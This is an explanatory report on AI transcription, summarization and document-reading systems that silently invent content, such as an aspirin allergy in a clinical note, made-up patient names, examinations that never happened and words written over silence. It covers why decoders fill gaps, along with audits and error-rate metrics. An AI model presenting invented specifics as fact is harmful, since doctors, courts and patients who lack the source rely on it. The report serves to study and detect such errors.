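# Detecting fabricated AI output when no one checks the original recording or document

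## What is silent fabrication, and why does it go unnoticed?

AI systems turn recordings, long texts and scanned documents into transcripts, summaries, clinical notes and database fields. They sometimes add something that nobody said or wrote. Engineers and journalists mostly call this hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer word. A fabrication is silent when the output shows no sign of it, so someone who has only the output can't tell the invented part from the rest.

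*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from an audit of three commercial ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. None of the consultations involved a real patient. In one, a clinician asks a person with chest pain about allergies. The answer is inaudible on the recording, but the note lists a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for suspected acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, so the false entry could lead a doctor to withhold it.

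A doctor who has only the note has no reason to doubt its entry about aspirin allergy. Some people are allergic to aspirin, and a clinician assessing chest pain should ask about it and record the answer. The entry looks exactly as it would if the patient had spoken clearly, so neither a spelling check nor an expert looking for medical oddities would catch it. The only evidence against it is a stretch of unintelligible sound in a recording the doctor doesn't have.

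A source is the original recording, text or image from which an AI system produces its output. In this case, the source is the recording and the output is the note. A downstream user is a person or program that relies on the output without seeing the source, as the doctor does here. Prescribing software that blocks aspirin orders for anyone with that allergy on file would also be a downstream user, and it would apply the entry every time.

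Fabrication is content in the output that nothing in the source supports, even if it happens to be true. The person on the chest-pain recording may have answered "aspirin", but the entry would still be a fabrication because nothing audible on the recording supports it.

Instead of guessing, a transcript or note can use a gap marker, which is an explicit sign such as "[inaudible]" or an empty field with a reason attached. Human experts who transcribe indistinct recordings for the courts also deliver a report that sets out the limitations of the audio and presents the transcript as an interpretation, as Harrington told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (POL0002)*. When the audio left a patient's name or sex unknown, the AI scribes that Fox and colleagues audited tended to "fill unknowns with invented specifics rather than flagging them". This describes the errors the auditors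 found; they didn't count how often a product did flag an unknown. One note gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A reader might question that name, but would have no reason to question an invented "Sarah".

### Mishearing, distortion and omission

Scribes make other errors as well, and the audit has examples of each.

- **Mishearing** puts a wrong word in place of a spoken one: Cetraben, a skin emollient, becomes cetirizine, an antihistamine.
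- **Distortion** keeps the subject and changes what the source conveyed about it: an ECG that the patient has yet to book at reception appears in the note as done.
- **Omission** leaves out something that matters: the patient answers the allergy question, and the note has a prescription but no allergy status.

The categories are not always easy to tell apart. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the splint as treatment given. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into any published classification of scribe errors. Under the definitions above, it is a distortion because the clinician did mention the splint.

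These differences change what a checker has to do. Someone who suspects a mishearing or a distortion can go to one moment in the recording and find the true words there. A fabrication may have no such moment, so the checker has to establish that nothing in the source supports the claim, which can mean listening to all of it. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the source and compare it with the output, because nothing in the output points to what is missing. A reader without the source has little chance of catching any of these errors unless the output happens to contradict itself, as when some of the notes with the splint contradicted their own treatment plan.

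### What has become of the source

Whether anyone can find a fabrication depends a good deal on whether the source still exists, whether anyone opens it, and how far removed the reader is from the original event. Four situations are worth distinguishing because they allow different checks.

Sometimes the source no longer exists. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press on a transcription tool that Nabla had built on OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool. Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, told the reporters that it erases the original audio for "data safety reasons", which made it impossible to compare a transcript with its recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected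 that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

Nabla (2024) responded within days. It said that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio to suppress hallucinations, and that storing every recording by default would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve. Clinicians could opt in to storing the recording of a single visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. The privacy argument is serious because recordings of medical visits are highly sensitive.

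The substitute check can miss fabrications, though, because it relies on a transcript that is itself AI output. Nabla's software splits each note into single facts, and a language model looks for proof of each in the transcript and the patient's context. If the speech recognition invents a sentence, a note that repeats it passes. Nabla also wrote that, over 9 million encounters, hallucination "has never been reported as a significant issue". Users can only report what they notice, so this is poor evidence about silent errors.

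Nabla's default has not changed since. According to its *Trust Center*, as of November 2026 the company does not store audio by default and keeps clinical notes for 14 days, a period that clients can change. *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023; last updated April 2024) explains that the software processes audio in chunks and discards each one, so it never holds a whole recording. The company also deletes transcripts after 14 days and the backups seven days later. On that schedule, three weeks after a visit the note is still in the patient's file, but the company has neither the audio nor the transcript, except for anything a clinician submitted as feedback.

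Like Nabla, OpenAI deletes the audio of recorded meetings immediately after transcription, according to its *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. The model wording for patients in NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises deletion once the clinician has checked the notes, so that check is the last chance to compare them with the audio. After deletion, an investigator can still compare the output with other records, look for contradictions within it or ask the people who were there.

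Other organisations keep the source, but nobody opens it. Commure, a scribe vendor, keeps audio, transcripts and generated notes for six years under its *Data retention policy*, but a recording helps only if somebody plays it. The British Home Office has a transcript of every asylum interview it summarises. Since April 2026 it has used a tool to condense these transcripts, and according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), the summary is what the official deciding the claim reads. The immigration law service EIN, citing the Home Office's evaluation, reported that the tool saved 23 minutes per case in the pilot by shortening the review of transcripts. That lost review time is largely when an official might have noticed that the summary was wrong.

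Outputs are easiest to check when the source still exists. When the Home Office checked 203 summaries, it found that 45 failed, which it could do because it still had the transcripts. Anyone with access to the sources can draw an audit sample, a set of outputs chosen by a stated rule and compared with their sources. But the people described in the outputs may not have that access. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, points out that asylum applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. In 2026, a trial judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no legal right to a scribe's recording of the visit, as reported in the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. In both cases, the person denied access is the one who would immediately recognize an invented sentence.

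Clinicians who sign a scribe's note and social workers who approve a summary of a home visit were present for the conversation, and they review from memory. Nabla openly relies on the clinician to check the note soon after the visit, with the "first-hand memory" they would have used to write it. Memory makes a large invention hard to miss. Social Work Today, for example, quotes a social worker whose AI summary indicated suicidal ideation when the client had never spoken of it.

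It's much less clear whether the same person would notice an invented date, or a denial of a symptom that nobody asked about. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss fluent inventions like these (an exact calendar date, for example, looks like diligence), but they say they inferred this from the form of the errors and did not measure what a signing clinician catches. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that they spent anything from a few minutes to hours on checking. A check against memory also leaves no record that a second person could use to repeat it.

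The text may also reach a reader who was not present and does not know that an AI system wrote it. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from the legal charity JUSTICE about social workers' records that end up as evidence in care proceedings. If a record says that a parent expressed suicidal thoughts and the parent tells the court, "I didn't say that," the judge may have no recording to check, because some of the tools delete their audio within 30 days as standard. JUSTICE's Ellen Lefley adds that a parent who did say it can also deny it, knowing that no recording exists.

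Some readers can't check the text against the sound even while it is playing. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf people reading captions cannot pick out fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". Readers who can't check the source depend on whatever comes with the output, such as gap markers or a link back to the recording. Without those, they can only judge whether the text is coherent, and a fluent fabrication will be.

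### A thousand transcripts

Claims about how well a check works use a few terms that are easy to confuse, but one table can define them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an office runs a check on 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a fabrication.

| | Contains a fabrication | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alert | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| No alert | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

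Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain the type of error in question, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real errors, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. The other 49 alerts are false alarms, which is 5% of the 980 transcripts without such an error.

The office can measure precision by opening the sources behind the 64 alerts. Recall is harder to measure because the five missed fabrications are among the 936 transcripts that raised no alert. The office has no particular reason to open the sources for those transcripts, but it can't find the missed fabrications without doing so.

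A check's precision also depends on how common errors are. Fox and colleagues report that one automated check for omissions flagged 24.6% of the notes that had one and 2.7% of the clean notes. At those rates, if 20 of a thousand notes were faulty, the check would correctly flag about 5 and raise 26 false alarms, a precision of 16%. If 200 were faulty, it would correctly flag about 49 and raise 22 false alarms, a precision of roughly 70%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to a buyer whose notes have a different error rate. The rates here come from a benchmark of notes with known omissions, and Fox and colleagues warn that the check needs to be retuned before use on real scribe notes.

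A confidence signal is a number or mark, produced by the system or read from its workings, that is meant to show how likely an output is to be right. The signal is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often the outputs are right, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. A calibrated signal can still fail to show which outputs are fabricated. Suppose 20 of a thousand transcripts contain fabrications and no other errors count. A system that marked every transcript "98%" would be perfectly calibrated, but the marks would not help anyone find the 20. For that, the signal must also be lower on the transcripts that contain fabrications.

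## Why do these systems invent content instead of leaving a gap?

Most current speech recognizers, summarizers and document readers write their output by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the source and from what they have already written. The output contains a gap only if the system has learned to write one or if other software removes text.

### Speech recognition

Whisper, the OpenAI model on which Nabla built its transcription tool, is the best-studied case. Its encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the sound from moment to moment. Its decoder then writes the transcript token by token, basing each one on those vectors and the tokens before it.

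If *x* is the sound and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the words, the decoder estimates the probability of each possible next word, P(*wₜ* | *w*₁ … *wₜ*₋₁, *x*). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to a product of two factors:

P(*wₜ* | *w*₁ … *wₜ*₋₁) × P(*x* | *w*₁ … *wₜ*)

The first factor is how likely the word is given only the words before it, and the second is how well the sound fits the word. Whisper doesn't calculate them separately, but treating them as separate makes it easier to see what happens when the sound fades.

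Suppose a patient says "I'm allergic to" and then names a drug. From the preceding words alone, a decoder might give penicillin a 40% probability, aspirin 20% and other drugs the rest. If the patient says "aspirin" clearly, the sound might fit that word 50 times better than any other, which raises aspirin to about 93%. But if a door slams over the drug's name, the sound fits every candidate equally badly and the probabilities don't change. Penicillin stays at 40%, and a decoder that always picks the most likely word writes "penicillin".

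Zolkepli (2026) writes of Whisper in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that "silence is not a token it can emit." Whisper does estimate the probability that a segment contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that this estimate comes from the same decoder that writes the text, and that the decoder can still give fluent sentences a high probability when there is little or no speech. Other software has to act on the estimate by discarding the segment. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program companies use to run such models, has no setting for this.

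Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested what Whisper writes when nobody is speaking. They collected 301,317 clips from four sound libraries and from artificial noise and silence, excluding anything that might include speech, human voices, singing or music, so any words in a transcript were invented. Whisper large-v3 produced words on 121,378 clips, or 40.3%. About 9% of those transcripts repeated a fragment over and over.

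"Thank you" made up about a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and the ten most common phrases accounted for more than half. The less common ones included "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues conclude that the phrases come from the video transcripts in Whisper's training data, where people say thanks at the end and subtitlers credit themselves. An invented "thank you" would look normal in a medical transcript, unlike a subtitle credit.

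The sound itself had little effect on which words Whisper produced. When the researchers cut or joined 200 clips to different lengths, the same sound often produced different text. Length mattered much more. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips.

Real recordings usually contain some speech, so the researchers also took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added noise before or after the speech. One second of noise had almost no effect. With 30 seconds, 44.5% of the transcripts contained a loop or one of the known stock phrases. This count would have missed invented text in any other words. A long pause while a doctor examines someone is a similar stretch of sound without speech, though the experiment did not test consultations.

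Zolkepli tested the same model on fewer clips and found even higher rates. The model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds. The settings may explain part of the difference, since Barański and colleagues told Whisper to expect English and Zolkepli did not specify a language.

The training material helps explain why the decoder rarely leaves a blank. Speech collections usually contain only the stretches in which someone talks, so a model trained on them sees hardly any clips whose correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli makes this argument about newer recognisers trained on Whisper's transcripts, and compares two collections using an automatic search for loops and for words written over non-speech. The search flagged 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut to the speech. It flagged 54.7%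 in AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but isn't cut this way. A developer who tests only on trimmed speech will therefore conclude that the problem is tiny. Common scoring rules also favour guessing, because they give no marks for a blank and full marks for a lucky guess.

If learned language patterns fill the gaps, a recogniser without a language model should fail differently. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers on English recordings with up to 30% of the sound blanked out. Wav2Vec2, which maps sound straight to letters, inserted phonetic garble and almost never got stuck in repetitive loops. The smallest version of Whisper tested inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in such loops. A reader without the recording is much better off with garble, because it looks wrong.

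But a strong language model didn't always make things worse. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which feeds sound into a full pretrained language model, inserted only 1,353 words under the same conditions. The two Granite-Speech models also use pretrained language models, but they compress the sound much more first, and they inserted 7,689 and 10,187 words, about half of them in loops. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the amount of acoustic detail reaching the decoder matters more than the size of the language model. The models also differ in their training data, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that difference.

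Research on Whisper's internals partly fits this explanation. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traced much of the looping to a single head in the decoder's cross-attention, which the decoder uses to draw on the audio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that switching off one head in the decoder's self-attention, which relates the words already written to one another, cut inventions on non-speech by more than 30%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues used the encoder's activity to distinguish clips that lead to inventions from clips that don't. Some of the information that would justify a gap is therefore present before the decoder writes a word.

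Engineers can't simply remove the language patterns as a defect, because they help a system recover mumbled words correctly far more often than they lead it to invent a word under a slammed door. On Ginjala and colleagues' undamaged recordings of American speakers, Wav2Vec2 got 32% of words wrong and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got under 5% wrong.

### Summaries and their headings

A summarizer has a harder task than a recognizer because it has to write sentences that nobody said. Like a recognizer, it predicts token by token, working from a transcript or recording, an instruction and often a template. One sentence of a clinical note may have to stand for several minutes of conversation, and the note can lose the qualifications that made the conversation accurate. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescriptions.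 In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded advice about those risks as given at this visit.

Summaries also present inferences as facts. In the audit, a patient said that a pain "started yesterday" and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026. A scribe in a clinic can reasonably calculate such a date from the date of the visit, but the products calculated it from the day the researchers ran the recordings. The note didn't show that software had calculated the date, so a reader would assume the patient had said it.

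The note template is another reason these systems invent content. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three audited products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls, in ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. In one, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has an examination section that describes the rash. In another case, the note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the measured vital signs, as 13.7°C.

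The template headings probably contribute. The model predicts each word from the preceding ones, and in ordinary clinical notes a finding nearly always follows the heading "Physical examination". The patient's own account of the rash then supplies plausible content. This is an inference, since Fox and colleagues could see only the finished notes and did not vary the templates. The third product never wrote up an examination that hadn't happened, but it received transcripts instead of audio, so its template may not be the reason. In 22 consultations, it omitted a diagnosis that the clinician had stated, and did so in both of its templates. Fox and colleagues attribute that to the product's note format. A vendor could easily test the effect of headings by running the same telephone calls with and without the examination section.

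### Fields that do not accept "not stated"

Software that extracts data from a text often requires the model to answer in a fixed format, which can force it to fill a database field instead of leaving a gap. Some of this software enforces the format by setting the probability of every disallowed token to zero, then scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100%.

In a hypothetical example, a field for smoking status accepts only "current", "former" or "never", and nobody mentioned smoking in the consultation. A model free to write anything might put 90% probability on "not stated", which is correct, 6% on "never", 3% on "former" and 1% on "current". Once the software removes "not stated", the probability of "never" rises from 6% to 60%, and "never" goes into the record. The database entry is then identical to that of a patient who said they had never smoked.

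Required fields with no option for missing or illegible information cause trouble for both AI systems and human clerks, but a clerk can write in the margin or ask someone. Form designers can fix this by adding "not stated" and "illegible" to every list of permitted values, or by allowing an empty field with a reason.

### Unreadable pages

Models don't necessarily mark gaps, even when they have a way to do so. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested document readers on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan military dictatorship, an archive that people search for evidence of human rights abuses. Some systems used traditional optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters by their shapes. Others were vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model much as Whisper joins a sound encoder to a decoder. If a system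 accepted free instructions, the researchers told it not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable.

Vision-language models still wrote plausible Spanish where no text could be recovered. Different models wrote different words for the same smudge, which is good evidence that the words came from the models and not from faint traces on the film. In lists of names, some models added people who weren't on the page, even when it was clear. Models also replaced one person or country with another in legible passages. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but did not count them, so their work doesn't show how often they occur.

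The usual accuracy score doesn't reveal these inventions, because it counts wrong characters and a false surname adds only a few. The best vision-language model got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system. An archive that chose a system by this score would get fewer misspellings, but its transcripts might also name people who never appeared in its files.

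Systems can also invent text when the image is clear. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) printed 1,455 clean, sharp pages in English, Chinese and Korean with about 5% of the characters altered, so that "standard" might become "sdanartd". A correct transcription had to reproduce the altered text, and most altered words did come out as printed. But when the document model olmOCR got a scrambled English word wrong, 58.6% of the time it had restored the ordinary spelling. The two traditional systems never did this, and neither did Gemini-3-Flash, a general vision-language model, so the habit isn't inevitable in vision-language models.

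The researchers then highlighted single words and asked one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read them. It changed 4.9% of the scrambled words back to the originals, but none of the words replaced with random letters, which resemble no particular word. It restored no words of eight or more letters. The model gave the altered words more attention than normal ones, so it hadn't skipped over them. Lee and colleagues also told two models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing, which reduced the damage from altered text by roughly 30 to 50%.

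Other experiments support this. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models and two traditional systems on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic with altered characters. All five models strayed further from the printed text than either traditional system did. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with artificial blur and obstructions, because existing models failed to distinguish what they could read on such documents from what they could not.

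Machines were silently substituting content before any of these models existed. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel reported that Xerox office scanners were changing numbers. A construction plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the scanners used a compression method called JBIG2, which can store one of several similar patches of a page and reuse it in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, the scanners replaced one number with another.

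These digits were crisp, so they lacked the blur that warns readers of an ordinary bad copy. The scanner contained no language model and no information about rooms, but like the newer systems, it filled every position with its best match and had no way to show when that match was poor. Xerox issued a software patch.

### From recording to database

Many products connect several of these systems, and each connection can remove a warning. The aspirin allergy from the chest-pain consultation is an example. Fox and colleagues saw only the note, so they can't say which stage supplied the allergy. The recogniser may have received noise where the answer should be, given "aspirin" a probability of perhaps 30%, with other answers close behind, and written "aspirin". A plain transcript has no place to record that probability.

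The summarizer then receives a text in which the guessed word looks like all the others, and writes "Allergies: aspirin". An extraction program turns that line into a coded entry in the patient's record. If the program reports a confidence score, it will probably be high because the word "aspirin" is written plainly in the note, but the score measures only how well the program read the note, not whether the note matches what the patient said. Prescribing software then blocks aspirin for that patient.

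The transcript, the note and the database now agree only because the note and the database repeat a guess made in the transcript. An "[inaudible]" in the transcript would have helped only if the summarizer had kept it and the database had a field that accepted it.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether AI scribes repeat an interpreter's mistakes. Three medical students acted out five scripted visits as a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. The researchers played the recordings to two ambient scribes. One carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other 12. When a patient said that a problem had begun three months ago and the interpreter said "more than three months", both notes gave the longer period.

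The recording contained both the original speech and the interpreter's version, so a scribe could in principle have noticed the conflict. Sometimes a scribe did use the original. For example, one note included a child's wheezing even though the interpreter had left it out. Mistakes in the patient's words ended up in the notes much more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10).

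A mistake that stays out of the note can still be dangerous. In one visit, the clinician advised Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes listed six. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that did not propagate, which is correct by their definition, but the patient went home with the wrong instruction and the note gives no sign of it. In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools. Without such borderline cases, the totals fall to 9 and 11. The exact rates matter less than the examples, because the test used 20 scripted errors and the August 2025 versions of the products.

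A study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026 gives some idea of whether a later model could catch an earlier stage's errors. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, and the researchers then asked language models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. One such recommendation, quoted in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

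Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge note, compared with 8.9% for health myths from Reddit. The myths were different claims, so the style of the text may not explain the whole gap. But the models were more likely to accept a statement when a line was added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, which suggests that signs of authority influence them. Across all the material, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some smaller models accepted more than 60%.

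Those models are old now, and newer ones may well do better on the cold milk example, since medical knowledge is enough to reject it. Medical knowledge doesn't help with the invented aspirin allergy, which is medically plausible.

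## How often does it happen, and how much do the figures depend on who counts?

Published hallucination rates for AI summaries of medical text run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Some of this spread comes from differences in models and source material. But researchers also calculate rates differently (per sentence, per note or per recording) and disagree about what counts as an error, so two teams could study the same notes and publish very different figures.

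### Speech

The best-known figure for speech recognition comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which ran 13,140 short clips of recorded interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in spring 2023. About 40% of the clips came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers expected invented text to differ between runs, so they used a program to pick out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. People then checked those clips. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run and about egg wash on the second.

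The checks confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The rate per transcript is lower, at 312 out of 26,280, or 1.2%, because some clips had an invention in only one of the two runs. The clips averaged ten seconds, so either rate means four or five inventions per hour of audio.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 cases of invented text as harmful: 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained web addresses or phrases typical of online video hosts. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the clips from other speakers. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their audio contained no speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. That fits the experiments in which long stretches without speech led Whisper to invent text.

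The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any fabricated text that came out the same both times. Stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" seem especially likely to repeat.

The figure is also out of date. OpenAI changed Whisper in late November 2023 to skip silences, and in December Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips. The researchers also reran 250 random clips to check whether the update had caused new failures, and found one. They found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But they had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them, so this test would have missed any clips on which only the other services fail.

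In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognisers that did well on a public leaderboard in June 2025, using real speech from company earnings calls. Paid annotators listened to each clip and marked any words in the transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. Every recogniser invented text. The share of clips affected ranged from 21.4% to 43.8%, and was 23.8% for Whisper large-v3.

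The choice of clips probably explains much of why this rate is almost twenty times the 2023 result. The annotators labelled 3,611 of the collection's 57,390 clips, chosen from those on which the seven recognisers disagreed most. Barański and colleagues therefore warn that their rates don't show how often recognisers invent text in ordinary use. But Whisper large-v3 invented text in about 860 of the annotated clips, so its rate over the whole collection must be at least 1.5%.

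That minimum isn't directly comparable with the 1.4% from 2023 either, because the annotators marked single words, whereas the earlier method looked for differences of several words. The most common inventions included harmless ones such as "you", "thank you" and "okay". But when Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade the inventions, it rated more than a quarter as severe even for the three recognisers with the mildest errors. Some inventions appeared in transcripts with only about 6% of their words wrong.

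### Three scribes and 565 notes

For clinical notes, the most useful count comes from the audit by Fox and colleagues that found the invented aspirin allergy. In June and August 2026 they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates, which brought the total to 565.

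Language models did most of the counting. Claude Opus 5 went through every note in twelve passes, looking for one known type of error in each of the first eleven and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each reviewed these candidates against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they defensibly could. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. Of the 5,898 candidates, 618 remained, about one in ten.

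Those 618 findings fall in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes contain at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes often found the same mistake, which raises the number of findings but not the share of notes. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though another way of grouping them gives 352 to 529.

The five largest groups of findings were:

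| Type of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or invented allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis stated aloud but missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| "Yesterday" or similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Examination findings from a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |

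The 31.3% includes any note whose only fault is a missing diagnosis, so it is not a fabrication rate. Grouped into broader classes, 33.5% of the findings were wrong content, 29.3% were additions, 23.1% were omissions and 7.4% were irrelevant or misplaced text. The rest fitted none of these classes.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name and sex. If the invented identities and calendar dates aren't counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues caution against expecting this rate from a scribe connected to patient records. Such a scribe might still get some dates wrong, and the record might prevent other errors.

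The rate also depended heavily on the consultations. It was 43.4% for notes on the British recordings and 28.3% for notes on the American visits. It was only 18.3% for the 30 scenarios that the researchers wrote to include details scribes tend to mishandle, and 13.5% for the ten they wrote without such details. Including these details therefore didn't inflate the overall figure, but a clinic with a different mix of patients should expect a different rate.

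Two clinicians checked separate samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, an author of the audit, upheld 20 of 21 accepted candidates. The other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12 accepted candidates in theirs. Both samples also included rejected candidates, 13 in total, and the clinicians judged all of them to be real errors.

The clinicians agreed with 45 of the 46 claims of error they were shown. Perhaps nearly all the claims were right, or perhaps clinicians tend to accept an error once someone has pointed it out. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Including a few plausible but false claims in the samples would have helped to distinguish them.

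The count probably misses more errors than it wrongly includes. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude Opus 5 dismissed as unimportant, and nobody knows how many errors it never proposed. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, but the scribes' terms of service kept them from publishing the notes.

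The audit also can't show whether AI scribes are worse than clinicians, because it included no notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues, which reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

### One sentence in 68

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reported a much lower figure. Two doctors compared each of 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found invented content in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of those 191 (44%) could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but only 16.7% of these omissions were that serious.

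Most of the transcripts came from the same set of mock British consultations that Fox and colleagues used, but the software was very different. Asgari and colleagues gave written transcripts to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so speech recognition could not add errors. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus, which makes scribe software.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, each covering 25 consultations. Most of the experiments tried different prompts or ways of producing a note. One setup produced 3 hallucinations in its 25 notes. Another, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54, more than a quarter of the study's total. The average therefore doesn't describe any product a clinic could buy. It also includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

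Most of the apparent twentyfold difference between 1.47% of sentences and 31.3% of notes could come from the choice of unit, so both figures could be right for similar notes. The notes in the sentence study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 65% of notes would contain none (0.9853²⁹) and 35% would contain at least one. Inventions probably cluster in some notes, which would lower the 35%. Its closeness to 31.3% is partly luck, because the audit also counted omissions and tested newer software.

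A hypothetical example shows how the figure changes with the unit counted. Suppose an office has 100 notes of 30 sentences each. Reviewers find 55 omissions and 45 invented sentences, which are spread across 30 of the notes. To find the inventions, they ran several overlapping searches that produced 900 suspected cases. They confirmed 90 of these, which count each invented sentence twice on average because the searches overlapped.

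| What the office could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sentences | 45 of 3,000 sentences | 1.5% |
| Notes with an invention | 30 of 100 notes | 30% |
| Inventions as a share of errors | 45 of 100 errors | 45% |
| Findings per note | 90 findings, 100 notes | 0.9 |
| Suspicions confirmed | 90 of 900 suspicions | 10% |

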